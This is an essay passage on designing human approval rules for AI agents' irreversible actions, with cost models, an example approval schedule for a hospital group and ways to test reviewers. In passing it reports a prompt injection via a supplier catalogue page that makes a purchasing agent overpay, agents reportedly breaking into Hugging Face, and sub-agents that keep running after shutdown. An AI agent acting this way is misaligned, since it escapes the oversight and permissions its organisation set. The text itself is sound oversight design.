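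An irreversible action therefore has to be better than waiting, not just better than never acting. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines quasi-option value as the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate choices. That gain is 4 for a harm of 60 and 7 for a harm of 200.

The stricter test can raise the approval threshold. Suppose three people review the action that could cost 200, with the same error rates as the approvers in the bank-details example. If two approve and one refuses, the odds that the action is sound are 9 × 4.5² ÷ 8, or about 23 to 1. If this were the last chance to act, odds above 20 to 1 would be enough, so 2-of-3 would be the right rule. But if the company can decide tomorrow with full information, wrongly refusing today costs only 2 instead of 10. Acting today then requires odds above 99 to 1. Only three approvals provide those odds, so the rule should be 3-of-3.

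Waiting is useful only if people learn something from it. With a harm of 200, if a day of checks caught only half of harmful actions, waiting would be worth −3 and the company should refuse the action permanently. The checks must catch at least 65% for waiting to be worthwhile.

The value of waiting varies widely. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forest's value right. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents valued the chance to learn more at over 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement. An organisation should probably start by making sure 200 is a sensible estimate of the harm.

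Arrow, Fisher and Henry's results cover all-or-nothing choices, which is what approvers face when they vote on a fixed request. Economists have disputed whether the results also hold when people can choose how much to do, such as how many records to delete. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the results usually do hold in such cases. People seem to behave roughly as the theory recommends. In *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, participants making investment decisions took less irreversible positions when they expected more information. Telling approvers when test results are due may therefore make them more willing to wait.

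### Testing whether an action can be undone

*Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an agent's action *reversible* if another action exactly cancels it, *compensable* if a follow-up can at least leave things in an acceptable state, and *irreversible* if no follow-up can do that at a reasonable cost. Renaming a file is reversible. Charging a customer twice is compensable because the company can return the money, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) likewise warns that compensable actions can do serious harm before anyone compensates for them. It sorts actions into five classes and requires approval for three by default.

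A label such as "reversible" is only as reliable as the plan for undoing the action. To judge that plan, approvers need to know who can carry it out, how quickly, with what resources, and which effects will be impossible to reverse by then.

| | Who can undo it | How fast | At what cost | What has escaped by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled email | An administrator, within the organisation's own mail system | Minutes | A little staff time | Whatever people have read or forwarded, and all copies sent outside |
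| Restored backup | IT staff with a working copy | Hours | Downtime and any changes since the last backup | Payments and messages based on the wrong data |
| Published weights | Nobody, once others have copies | Never | Not applicable | Every copy and altered version |

The last column is the easiest to overlook, because an undo command may succeed while the action's consequences continue. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of reverting a local file, which does not retract a release. But if the download log shows that nobody has downloaded the released weights yet, removing them may still be enough.

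The time needed to undo an action includes the time it takes to notice the mistake. Being able to restore data in four hours is little help if the last good backup expires before anyone notices the error. Someone who knows how to undo the action must also be on duty and have the necessary access. If the agent can delete the backups, one bad instruction could destroy them along with the data.

Even a fairly reliable undo may not justify acting at once. Suppose the company has a net loss of 15 if it undoes the action, but loses 200 if the undo fails. Acting now is better than waiting a day only if the undo works more than 97% of the time. If the undo relies on a backup that works 90% of the time, acting now is worth 5.65 and waiting is worth 7.

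Few organisations could show that an undo works that reliably without practising it. Zhu and Cai's review of AI agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), found better evidence that agents can act than that they can recover from errors. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the recovery steps and shows them before approval. Approvers could then ask someone to try those steps on a test copy. *Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a snapshot before every destructive action, but acknowledges that this may not help with sent emails or other effects outside the organisation's systems.

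Irreversibility alone doesn't justify a strict rule. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible too. An agent needs no approval to permanently delete a duplicate temporary file, but it probably does to delete a customer's only family photographs. Sunstein would add that some losses differ in kind from losing money, so a figure like 200 may not fully describe them.

### When reversible steps add up

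Suppose an agent moves a customer database to a new system. It copies the records, sends new orders to the new system, shuts down the old one and lets the old backups expire. Staff could reverse each step soon after the agent takes it. But once a week's orders exist only in the new system, returning to the old one means losing those orders or entering them again, and after the backups expire, staff can no longer restore the old system.

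Small chances of failure also accumulate. If staff have a 97% chance of reversing each of ten steps, and the failures are independent, they have only a 74% chance of reversing all ten.

*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes a similar problem in polluted lakes. As nutrients build up, algae grow and trout decline. The trout may recover after some years if the pollution stops early, but if it stops later, another species may have taken their place and the trout may never return, even when the water is clean. Nobody knows in advance exactly when it will be too late for the trout to recover.

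An organisation should therefore approve the whole sequence before the agent starts and require a second vote, with a high threshold, before the last step the agent can still undo. If the organisation doesn't know which step that is, as with the lake, it has to hold the second vote early. Approving each step separately at a low threshold would let the agent complete an irreversible action without anyone voting on the whole action.

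Combining agents can cause the same problem. One agent may have permission to export a customer list to an internal folder, and another may have permission to email files from that folder. Together they can send the list outside the company. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing such combinations as a whole system, because a combination can have capabilities that no single agent has.

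Going back can also become more expensive even when no technical obstacle exists. According to *The irreversibility effect in the choice among large projects*, when large projects have to be done one after another, today's choice affects the returns on later ones and so resembles an irreversible decision. A company that has retrained its staff and rewritten its contracts around the new database can still return to the old one, but it has less reason to do so each month.

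### Different thresholds for starting and stopping

Stopping an agent partway through a harmful action should not require three people just because starting the action did. An organisation can set a high *start threshold*, a low *stop threshold* and a high threshold for resuming. For instance, it might require three of five people to begin a deletion, let any one of them pause it, and require three to resume it.

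With the error rates used earlier, a 3-of-5 rule lets about 6% of harmful actions start. Suppose each of the five people then has an independent 50% chance of noticing the harm before it becomes permanent. About 2.9% of harmful actions run to completion if stopping them also takes three people, compared with 0.2% if any one person can stop them.

The second figure is too optimistic if people who approved an action are slow to see their mistake. If only those who refused can notice the harm, at least 1.4% of harmful actions still run to completion. It therefore makes sense to let more people pause an action than can approve it, including the engineers who run the affected systems.

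A low stop threshold also causes more unnecessary pauses. If each of five people has a 5% chance of mistakenly pausing a sound action, someone will pause 23% of sound actions. With the response times used earlier, getting three answers takes about 24 minutes on average, which is a short delay for a deletion that could have waited until next week.

Separate thresholds for starting and stopping an action loosen Cox and McCubbins's trade-off between acting and committing. An organisation can stop quickly and still commit firmly to not starting without broad agreement. The same applies to standing permissions, such as an agent's access to the payroll system. But the organisation is less able to commit to continuing, so a supplier who relies on an agent's automatic payments has less assurance of being paid if any one of five people can suspend them.

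This arrangement fails when stopping is harmful. If someone pauses a payroll run halfway through, half the staff go unpaid, and pausing the database move might leave orders split between two systems. Before the action starts, the organisation should mark the points where the agent can safely stop. A pause would then take effect at the next such point, and stopping sooner would need more people to agree.

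If one member of the pool can pause an action again after every vote to resume, a rule requiring three of five approvers to start it works as if all five had to agree, and hold-outs regain their bargaining power. To prevent this, the organisation can hold the vote to resume by a fixed deadline, with deputies replacing anyone who is absent. Someone who loses that vote should need new evidence, or a second person's support, to pause the action again. Letting the pause expire automatically would be simpler, but an irreversible action could then resume because nobody had responded to the pause.

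### Carrying out an action in stages

Some harms become visible only when an agent acts. In later work that Ha-Duong quotes, Fisher and Hanemann argue that the case for some development is stronger if only development can reveal its consequences. In such cases, approvers can let the agent carry out a small part of the action first.

Suppose, in the example with a harm of 200, that trying 5% of the action for a day reveals whether it is harmful, while waiting reveals nothing. If the harm is proportional to the size of the trial, a harmful trial causes a harm of 10. The staged approach is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 2 = +6, compared with −11 for doing everything at once and 0 for refusing. The trial is worthwhile if it covers less than 35% of the action.

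A trial may be too small to reveal a rare fault. If an agent's deletion rule wrongly removes one active account in 10,000, a trial on 100 accounts has a 1% chance of including such an error. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 accounts. A trial can also easily miss harms that appear late, since customers may not notice that an old invoice is gone until they file their taxes.

A smaller trial does not always do less harm. If a developer gives its model's weights to ten outside testers and one leaks them, the result may be as bad as full publication. It would be safer to let the testers use the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can cut off access. But the developer would then learn little about what people could do after removing the safeguards from their own copy.

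The threshold can rise with each stage. One person might approve deleting 100 accounts that staff can restore, while deleting the remaining 99,900 requires four of five approvers. The count has to include everything the agent has already deleted. Otherwise, someone could avoid the higher threshold by getting a thousand small deletions approved one at a time.

### Waiting after approval

An organisation can also put a delay between approval and effect. A company might hide dormant accounts for 30 days before erasing them, so that staff can still restore them. Some email programs offer an "undo" button by holding each message for a few seconds before sending it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* classes a trade within its cancellation window as partially reversible, but a released wire transfer as irreversible.

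The delay is less useful when the approvers have already stopped more of the harmful actions. For the earlier action, with a 10% chance of being harmful and a harm of 200, the table shows the most harm a one-day delay could prevent if people caught every remaining mistake during it.

| Approval rule | Approved actions that are harmful | Most that a day's delay could save |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 2.4% | 4.8 |
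| 4-of-5, separate judgements | 0.08% | 0.2 |
| 4-of-5, judgement shared 30% of the time | 0.8% | 1.6 |

Waiting a day means a loss of 2, so it can be worthwhile after one approval but not after four. If the harm were 2,000 instead, waiting could prevent a loss of up to 16 under 4-of-5 with shared judgements, but still less than 2 with separate ones. Delay is therefore most useful when approvers tend to make the same mistakes and new information could reveal them.

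The people the action affects are a good source of that information. A customer who hears that the company will erase their account in 30 days can object, even without a vote. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends giving customers a way to contest an action without access to an employee's agent console. If nobody tells the customers and no employee is assigned to check, the company waits 30 days and learns very little.

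Advance notice can also give someone time to cause harm. An employee who learns that an agent will revoke his access on Friday has until Friday to copy files. The company should revoke his access at once and let him appeal afterward, because it can restore access but cannot recover the copies.

### When inaction is irreversible

People often object that failing to act can also do permanent harm. Fisher and Hanemann model a case in which the irreversible damage comes from not controlling pollution. A government that cleans up a lake and later learns the lake was never in danger can allow pollution again, but if it waits and the trout die out, it may be unable to correct the mistake. The value of keeping options open therefore favours whichever choice leaves more room to use new information, which may be to act.

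Sometimes both choices close off options. Sunstein writes that environmental policy often involves "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, while some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. The climate models that Ha-Duong reviews give different results on which consideration is stronger, though his own calculations mostly favour earlier cuts. The theory identifies what to compare, but the answer depends on the estimates.

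An organisation can make the same comparison when an agent proposes to wipe servers that an intruder seems to be copying. Suppose the alarm has a 10% chance of being false, and wiping the servers needlessly would cost the organisation 200. If the alarm is real, waiting an hour to find out would let the intruder copy records, which would cost the organisation 30. The expected cost of wiping at once is 0.1 × 200 = 20, and that of waiting is 0.9 × 30 = 27, so wiping at once is better.

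But the organisation may also be able to disconnect the servers for an hour, which would stop the copying without destroying anything. If this costs 5, it is better than both other options. When approving and refusing an action both risk permanent harm, approvers should look for a temporary alternative before they vote on the permanent action. The temporary action can have a much lower threshold because it is easy to undo.

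Most delays do less damage than that, but the damage adds up. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that delaying an action often gradually reduces its benefits and sometimes misses the moment when it would have worked. In the example at the start, the action is worth 9 on average before subtracting 2 for each day of delay, so waiting five days more than cancels the gain. Approvers who postpone a decision should therefore record what they expect to learn, who will find it out and by what date. If the information hasn't arrived by then, they should decide without it.

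## Writing an approval schedule and testing it

An *approval schedule* is an organisation's written table listing the k-of-n rule, deadline and default for each action. For example, a hypothetical hospital group runs its own wards and computer network, sells medicines through an online pharmacy, and has trained an AI model to read scans. Its AI agents can propose refunding a customer, disconnecting a ward from the network, publishing the model's weights, and wiping servers that an intruder is copying.

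### Listing the actions and estimating their costs

The list has to cover everything the agents' permissions allow, not just what staff expect them to do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the incident showed that a threshold governs only actions that reach the approvers. The group therefore withdraws any permission the schedule doesn't need, and the host blocks any call that doesn't match any of its rows.

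For each action, staff then estimate the four quantities in the expected-loss formula. The figures here are invented. Real estimates would come from incident records and the people who would have to clean up after a mistake, as well as from the team that wants the agent.

| Action | Share of requests that are harmful | Loss if a harmful one goes ahead | Loss if a sound one is refused | Cost of each hour's wait |
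|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of £140 | 1% | £140 | £10 | 10p |
| Disconnecting one ward for an hour | 30% | £2,000 | £50,000 | £10,000 |
| Publishing weights | 5% | £5 million | £100,000 | £10 |
| Wiping servers during a theft | 5% | £500,000 | £300,000 | £60,000 |

The ward figures apply only to wards that have practised working on paper. They would be far too low for an operating theatre or intensive care, where an hour offline could kill a patient. The group requires a clinician and an engineer to agree before the agent disconnects anything in those areas.

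### Actions that can go ahead without approval

Legal limits apply before any calculation of how many approvers to require. For example, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) say in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that decisions with legal effect on a person need human review under EU data protection law, whatever the review costs.

Reviewing a £140 refund takes a support worker two minutes, which costs £1 at £30 an hour. With the error rates and response times used earlier, the reviewer also wrongly refuses one sound refund in ten and keeps the customer waiting for half an hour, which raises the cost of a review to about £2.04. The review prevents 80% of an expected harm of £1.40, or £1.12, so it isn't worth doing. It becomes worthwhile when the refund reaches about £255, and the group sets the limit at £250.

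Darapaneni and colleagues also cite a result from information security that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. For the refund, that limit would be 52p, or about a minute of reviewing.

The limit on each refund does not stop an attacker from requesting ten thousand of them, so the group also caps unreviewed refunds at £20,000 a day. The usual daily total is about £11,000. With the cap, an attacker requesting £140 refunds could get at most 142 of them in a day without review, instead of ten thousand worth £1.4 million.

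Disconnecting a ward for up to an hour also needs no prior approval. Going ahead every time loses an average of £600 per alarm, because 30% of alarms are false and each false one costs £2,000. A 1-of-5 rule would save about £200 of that, but its six-minute wait would cost £1,000. The approvers instead vote on whether the ward should stay disconnected.

### When unreviewed errors spread

These calculations treat each action separately, but one error can lead to others. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's catalogue page containing a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If staff had checked a random fifth of the orders, with an 80% chance of spotting the problem in each order checked, they would have found it after about six orders on average.

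Their cost model is meant for choosing how much to review in such cases. Let a be the share of actions that go ahead without review, c_r the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action if errors don't spread, and β a measure of how strongly they do spread. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first part is the cost of reviewing and the second is the harm from actions that nobody reviewed. Raising a slightly saves c_r in reviewing but adds h + 2βha in harm. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

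a* = (c_r − h) / (2βh)

If h is at least c_r, the organisation should review everything. If the formula gives 1 or more, it should review nothing. Otherwise, it should review only some actions.

Suppose a review costs £2 and an unreviewed action does £1 of harm on average.

| Spread of errors (β) | Share to review | Cost per action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | £1.00 |
| 0.5 | None | £1.50 |
| 1 | 50% | £1.75 |
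| 1.5 | 67% | £1.83 |
| 3 | 83% | £1.92 |

When β is 0, the formula for a* divides by zero, and the best policy is to review everything if h exceeds c_r and nothing otherwise. Full autonomy can be the best choice even when errors spread, as the row for 0.5 shows, although Darapaneni and colleagues, whose formula this is, write that it isn't. They also give 0.78 as the best unreviewed share when β is 1.5 and harm is a third of the review cost, but the formula gives 0.67. It gives 0.78 when harm is three-tenths of the review cost.

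Nobody has estimated these parameters, as the three acknowledge, so the model is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for setting a percentage. It also assumes that reviewers catch every harmful action. If they catch 80%, and we ignore the spread from those they miss, the numerator becomes c_r − 0.8h, and the best share to review at a β of 1.5 falls from 67% to 60%. The model also leaves out fatigue and treats all actions alike, whereas a sensible organisation would review the riskiest ones first. Darapaneni and colleagues accordingly recommend a separate level of autonomy for each class of action.

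For the £140 refund, skipping review is still the best choice only if β is below about 0.2. The pharmacy's agent doesn't use earlier refunds as precedents, so errors probably spread little. To test this, staff check a random 5% of small refunds afterwards for mistakes with a common cause.

### The hard case: wiping servers during a theft

Suppose an intruder is copying patient records and an attempt to disconnect the servers has failed. Wiping the servers on a false alarm would destroy data worth £500,000, refusing a justified wipe would cost £300,000, and each hour of waiting would cost £60,000. The table gives the expected loss per request in thousands of pounds.

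| Rule | Original estimates | Delay costs twice as much | A wrong wipe costs twice as much | Both double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 25.0 | **25.0** | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1-of-5 | 22.8 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| 2-of-5 | **20.2** | 33.7 | **26.8** | **40.3** |
| 3-of-5 | 27.4 | 50.9 | 28.8 | 52.3 |
| 4-of-5 | 61.9 | 100.4 | 62.1 | 100.6 |

The 2-of-5 rule is best on the original estimates. It lets through 26% of wrong wipes, which costs £6,600 on average, and hardly ever blocks a justified one. Waiting for the second approval costs £13,500, which is most of the rule's loss. A 3-of-7 rule would lower the total to about £19,000, but two more people would have to answer every alarm.

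If a wrong wipe does twice as much harm as assumed, 2-of-5 is still the best rule, with 3-of-5 close behind. If delay does twice as much harm, it becomes better to let the agent wipe the servers at once, without approval. Publishing that rule would be dangerous, because anyone who could fake the alarm could make the agent destroy the servers. If fake alarms raised the share of harmful requests from 5% to just over 7%, requiring approval would be better again.

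The advantage of 2-of-5 also depends on the approvers judging independently. If all five share one judgement 30% of the time, the expected loss under 2-of-5 rises to about £28,000, more than with no approval. The increase comes mostly from justified wipes that all five refuse together. One approver should therefore look at the network traffic and another at the server's records, instead of both reading the agent's summary.

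If engineers disconnect the servers, the intruder can't copy any more data, and waiting might cost only £5,000 an hour. The best rule is then 3-of-5, which has an expected loss of £5,800, compared with £7,800 for 2-of-5. The schedule has a row for each situation.

### The finished schedule

| Action | Approvals needed | Deadline | If too few people answer | Who can stop or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
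| Refund up to £250, within the daily cap | None | None | Not applicable | Any support worker can pause the agent |
| Refund over £250 | 1, from a support worker chosen at random | One working day | The support manager decides | Any support worker, until payment |
| Unreviewed refunds beyond the daily cap | 2 of 5 finance staff | Four hours | Refunds stay paused | Any of the five |
| Disconnecting a ward for up to an hour | None | None | Not applicable | One clinician and one engineer together |
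| Keeping the ward disconnected for another hour | 1 of 5 on-call engineers | End of the current hour | The ward stays disconnected and the duty director is called | One clinician and one engineer together |
| Publishing weights | 4 of 5 staff and 1 of 2 outside reviewers | 30 days | No publication | Any of the seven, until the upload |
| Wiping servers that an intruder is still copying | 2 of 5 on-call security staff | 30 minutes | Wipe if the alerts arrived and nobody refused; otherwise hold and call the duty director | Any of the five, until the wipe starts |
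| Wiping disconnected servers | 3 of 5 security staff | 24 hours | The servers stay disconnected | Any of the five, until the wipe starts |

The system chooses which support worker reviews a larger refund, and a refusal closes the request, so the agent can't ask one person after another until someone approves. Reconnecting a ward requires approval from both a clinician and an engineer, because the clinician knows what the patients need and the engineer knows whether the malicious software is still spreading.

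Publishing weights has the strictest rule because nobody can recall the copies and a month's delay does little harm. The two outside reviewers add more than two extra colleagues would. Suppose staff share one judgement 30% of the time, but the outsiders judge independently. The expected loss, excluding the cost of anyone's time, is then about £15,000, compared with £20,400 under a 5-of-7 rule where all seven approvers are staff. The outsiders need contracts that the group can't end over a refusal.

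On these estimates, wiping the servers when nobody answers loses £25,000 on average and refusing loses £285,000, so wiping is the better default even though it can't be undone. Refusal would be better only if more than 37.5% of requests were harmful. The system must still confirm that the alerts arrived, as with any rule that treats silence as consent.

Pausing an agent also has to stop any agents it has launched. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that these agents can keep running after someone shuts down the agent supervising them. They recommend that a shutdown be passed along the chain and that agents stop by themselves after a time limit.

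### Checking the load on reviewers

A schedule can have the right rule in every row and still require more work than the reviewers can do. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) sets out the basic check, which is to multiply the number of requests by the time a proper review takes and compare the result with the reviewers' available time. If the reviews need more time than is available, either some requests go unreviewed or each gets less attention.

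The pharmacy makes 400 refunds a day, about 40 of them over £250. Reviewing those takes 80 minutes, and reviewing the random sample of smaller refunds takes another 36. The support team has 180 minutes a day for this work, which is enough for both. Reviewing all 400 would take 800 minutes, and spreading the available time evenly would leave 27 seconds for each refund.

Reviewers' wages may understate the cost of a review, because every request further back in the queue waits while they read. *Queue &amp; AI* (2026) models such queues and adds this delay to the cost of each review, so only requests above a certain risk are worth checking. If ten requests are waiting and each costs £6 per hour of delay, a two-minute review adds £2 in waiting costs, twice the reviewer's pay for those two minutes.

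The check also depends on how good the reviewers are. *READY or Not* (2026) compared 496 policies for dividing cases between an agent and human reviewers, each of which had to meet a reliability target. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At 80%, 311 of the policies sent every case to a person. Weaker review led to more reviewing because a fixed target doesn't allow more errors, whereas in the cost model it makes reviewing less worthwhile. An organisation bound by such a target should measure its reviewers' success rate before deciding how many to hire.

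Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. They also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep the skills they need to judge the agents' work.

### Planting bad requests

The most direct test of approvers is to send them requests they should refuse. The host has to block these requests even if the approvers let them through. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what people catch under their normal workload with what they catch when they have enough time. If they do much better with more time, the group needs to reduce the workload. If they do badly both times, it needs to improve the training or the information on the screen.

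Airports already test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and under EU rules, screeners who detect too few must retrain. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the inserted images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample, they judged 34% of the images unrealistic in some way, for instance because a gun lay where no terrorist would hide it. A planted refund request should therefore include a plausible order number and courier record, or approvers will learn to recognize the tests without getting better at detecting fraud.

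Planted requests can also improve people's attention, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among L shapes, and only 10% of the ordinary images contained one. Adding 50 images with a known target, followed by feedback, helped them find more of the real targets without a noticeable increase in false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the planted images. Tests that use only forged invoices may therefore do little to help approvers notice a misleading disconnection alarm.

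A group learns little about one approver from a handful of tests. Suppose an approver normally approves 20% of harmful requests, and the group wants to know if that rate has doubled. If it plants ten harmful requests and sets an alert for four or more approvals, it would detect the change 62% of the time and wrongly flag an unchanged approver 12% of the time. With thirty requests and an alert at ten approvals, those figures are 82% and 6%. Thirty fake server alarms would exhaust an on-call team, so the group could replay old alarms in a scheduled session, though that won't show how people perform at 3 a.m.

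The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also suggests testing reviewers with deliberately misleading information. Its *Human review* advises organisations to set target accuracy rates and tolerances in their test plans, and to consider switching to manual review if automated decisions fall below the set level.

### Measures from everyday use

The approval application can record how long each decision takes. If a proper check of a refund takes two minutes and the median approval takes fifteen seconds, most approvers can't be reading the courier's record. A long decision time is weaker evidence of a proper check, since the approver may have left the screen open during lunch, so it helps to record which documents they opened as well.

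Refusal rates should be compared with an expected rate. With 5% of requests harmful and the usual error rates, each approver should refuse about 13.5% of requests to wipe servers. If the rate falls to 3%, the alarms may have become more accurate or the approvers may have stopped checking. Planted requests can show which happened. The ICO recommends recording the reasons whenever a reviewer overrides an AI decision. These records also show whether one approver refuses for reasons that nobody else accepts.

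Queue age, the time since the oldest unanswered request arrived, shows whether people are answering as fast as the schedule assumes. Under the 2-of-5 rule, the second answer should take more than 30 minutes only about 6% of the time. If it takes that long much more often, the estimate of response times is wrong.

Drills should include days when some approvers are away. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends test approvals every 90 days to check whether team members are active and reachable. If one of the five security staff is missing, the 2-of-5 rule becomes 2-of-4 and the expected loss rises from £20,200 to £23,100. If two are missing, it rises to £35,600, which is more than the expected loss with no approval.

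To test the criteria for urgency, the group can take past requests labelled urgent, remove the label, mix them with ordinary requests and ask people from another team which could have waited. Reviewers should see only what was known at the time, because knowing that an attack turned out to be serious makes almost any haste look justified. If they think half of the urgent requests could have waited, the criteria are too loose.

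### Results that justify a different rule

The group shouldn't change a threshold after every bad week. For wiping servers that an intruder is still copying, 2-of-5 remains the best five-approver rule when one estimate varies over a fairly wide range and the others stay fixed.

| Measurement | Range in which 2-of-5 is best | Best rule below the range | Best rule above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
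| Cost of an hour's delay | £17,000–£81,000 | 3-of-5 | No approval |
| Cost of a wrong wipe | £370,000–£1.2 million | No approval | 3-of-5 |
| Average time each person takes to answer | 8–40 minutes | 3-of-5 | No approval |
| Harmful requests that each approver passes | 9–29% | 1-of-5 | No approval |

"No approval" in the last two rows means that approvers are too slow or too careless to be worth waiting for. The group should try to fix that before it removes them. Slow answers are a reason to enlarge the pool or pay people to be on call. If approvers pass more than 29% of harmful requests, the extra delay from a higher threshold outweighs the harm it prevents, so giving approvers better evidence or a lighter workload would help more.

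The group also needs enough results to be sure that a figure has left its range. If each of the five approvers judges 30 different planted requests and together they pass 20%, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. The 150 combined results would rule out a true rate of 29%, whereas a single approver's 30 results would not.

### Who can change the schedule

The people who can change the schedule can weaken any rule in it. California school bonds used to need a two-thirds vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement, and in 2000, 53.4% of voters lowered it to 55%. Barbera and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, use this example to ask which voting rules can survive a vote on whether to keep them.

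A constitution can be described by two numbers: s, the votes needed for ordinary decisions, and S, the votes needed to change s. A constitution is *self-stable* if no alternative to s has the support of at least S members. The more proposals a member expects to favour, the lower the s that member tends to want.

In one of their examples, three of five members each have a 1/2 chance of favouring a proposal and prefer a threshold of two. The fourth has a 3/8 chance and prefers three, and the fifth has a 3/16 chance and prefers four. Suppose the same threshold applies to proposals and to changes in the threshold. If it is two, the fourth and fifth members have enough votes to raise it to three. Once it is three, the other three members can lower it again. Thresholds of one, four and five don't last either. But if changing the threshold took three votes, a threshold of two would last, because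 only two members want to raise it.

Barbera and Jackson call it "dangerously simplistic" to use the same rule for ordinary decisions and for changing the rule itself. They prove that combining majority rule for ordinary decisions with unanimity for changing that rule is always self-stable. In a group with an odd number of members, it is enough to require all but one member to agree to the change. The median of the members' preferred thresholds is also stable if changing it takes at least a majority.

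Amazon's approval system seems to use the same threshold for approving actions and for changing the approval team. According to AWS's *Update an approval team*, an administrator can propose a new threshold or new approvers, and the existing team has 24 hours to approve the change. The team can make such changes if it has enough active members to meet its threshold. Under a 2-of-5 rule, two approvers and an administrator could apparently replace the other three approvers. The system requires a threshold of at least two and a team of at least three, which prevents some mistakes, and AWS recommends a threshold below the size of the team.

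The hospital group puts five people in charge of the schedule: the heads of pharmacy, nursing, security and legal affairs, and a patient representative. For each row, they start from the calculated rule, and each names a preferred threshold. If the five answers are 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, they choose the median, 3. Changing it later takes four votes, so neither the two members who want it lower nor the two who want it higher can change it on their own. If an incident convinces four members that the rule is wrong, they can change it.

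This protects a rule from small shifts of opinion, but a stable rule can still be bad. The model also counts a member's disappointment equally whether a proposal passes or fails, which is clearly wrong for publishing weights. The group therefore lets any two members tighten a row for 30 days, after which the old rule returns unless four members vote to keep the change. Loosening a row always takes four votes, as does replacing a member, and the software accepts a new threshold only with a record of the vote. For publishing weights, one of the two outside reviewers must also agree to any loosening. Otherwise, four members could remove the outside reviewers from the schedule and leave publication to the staff.
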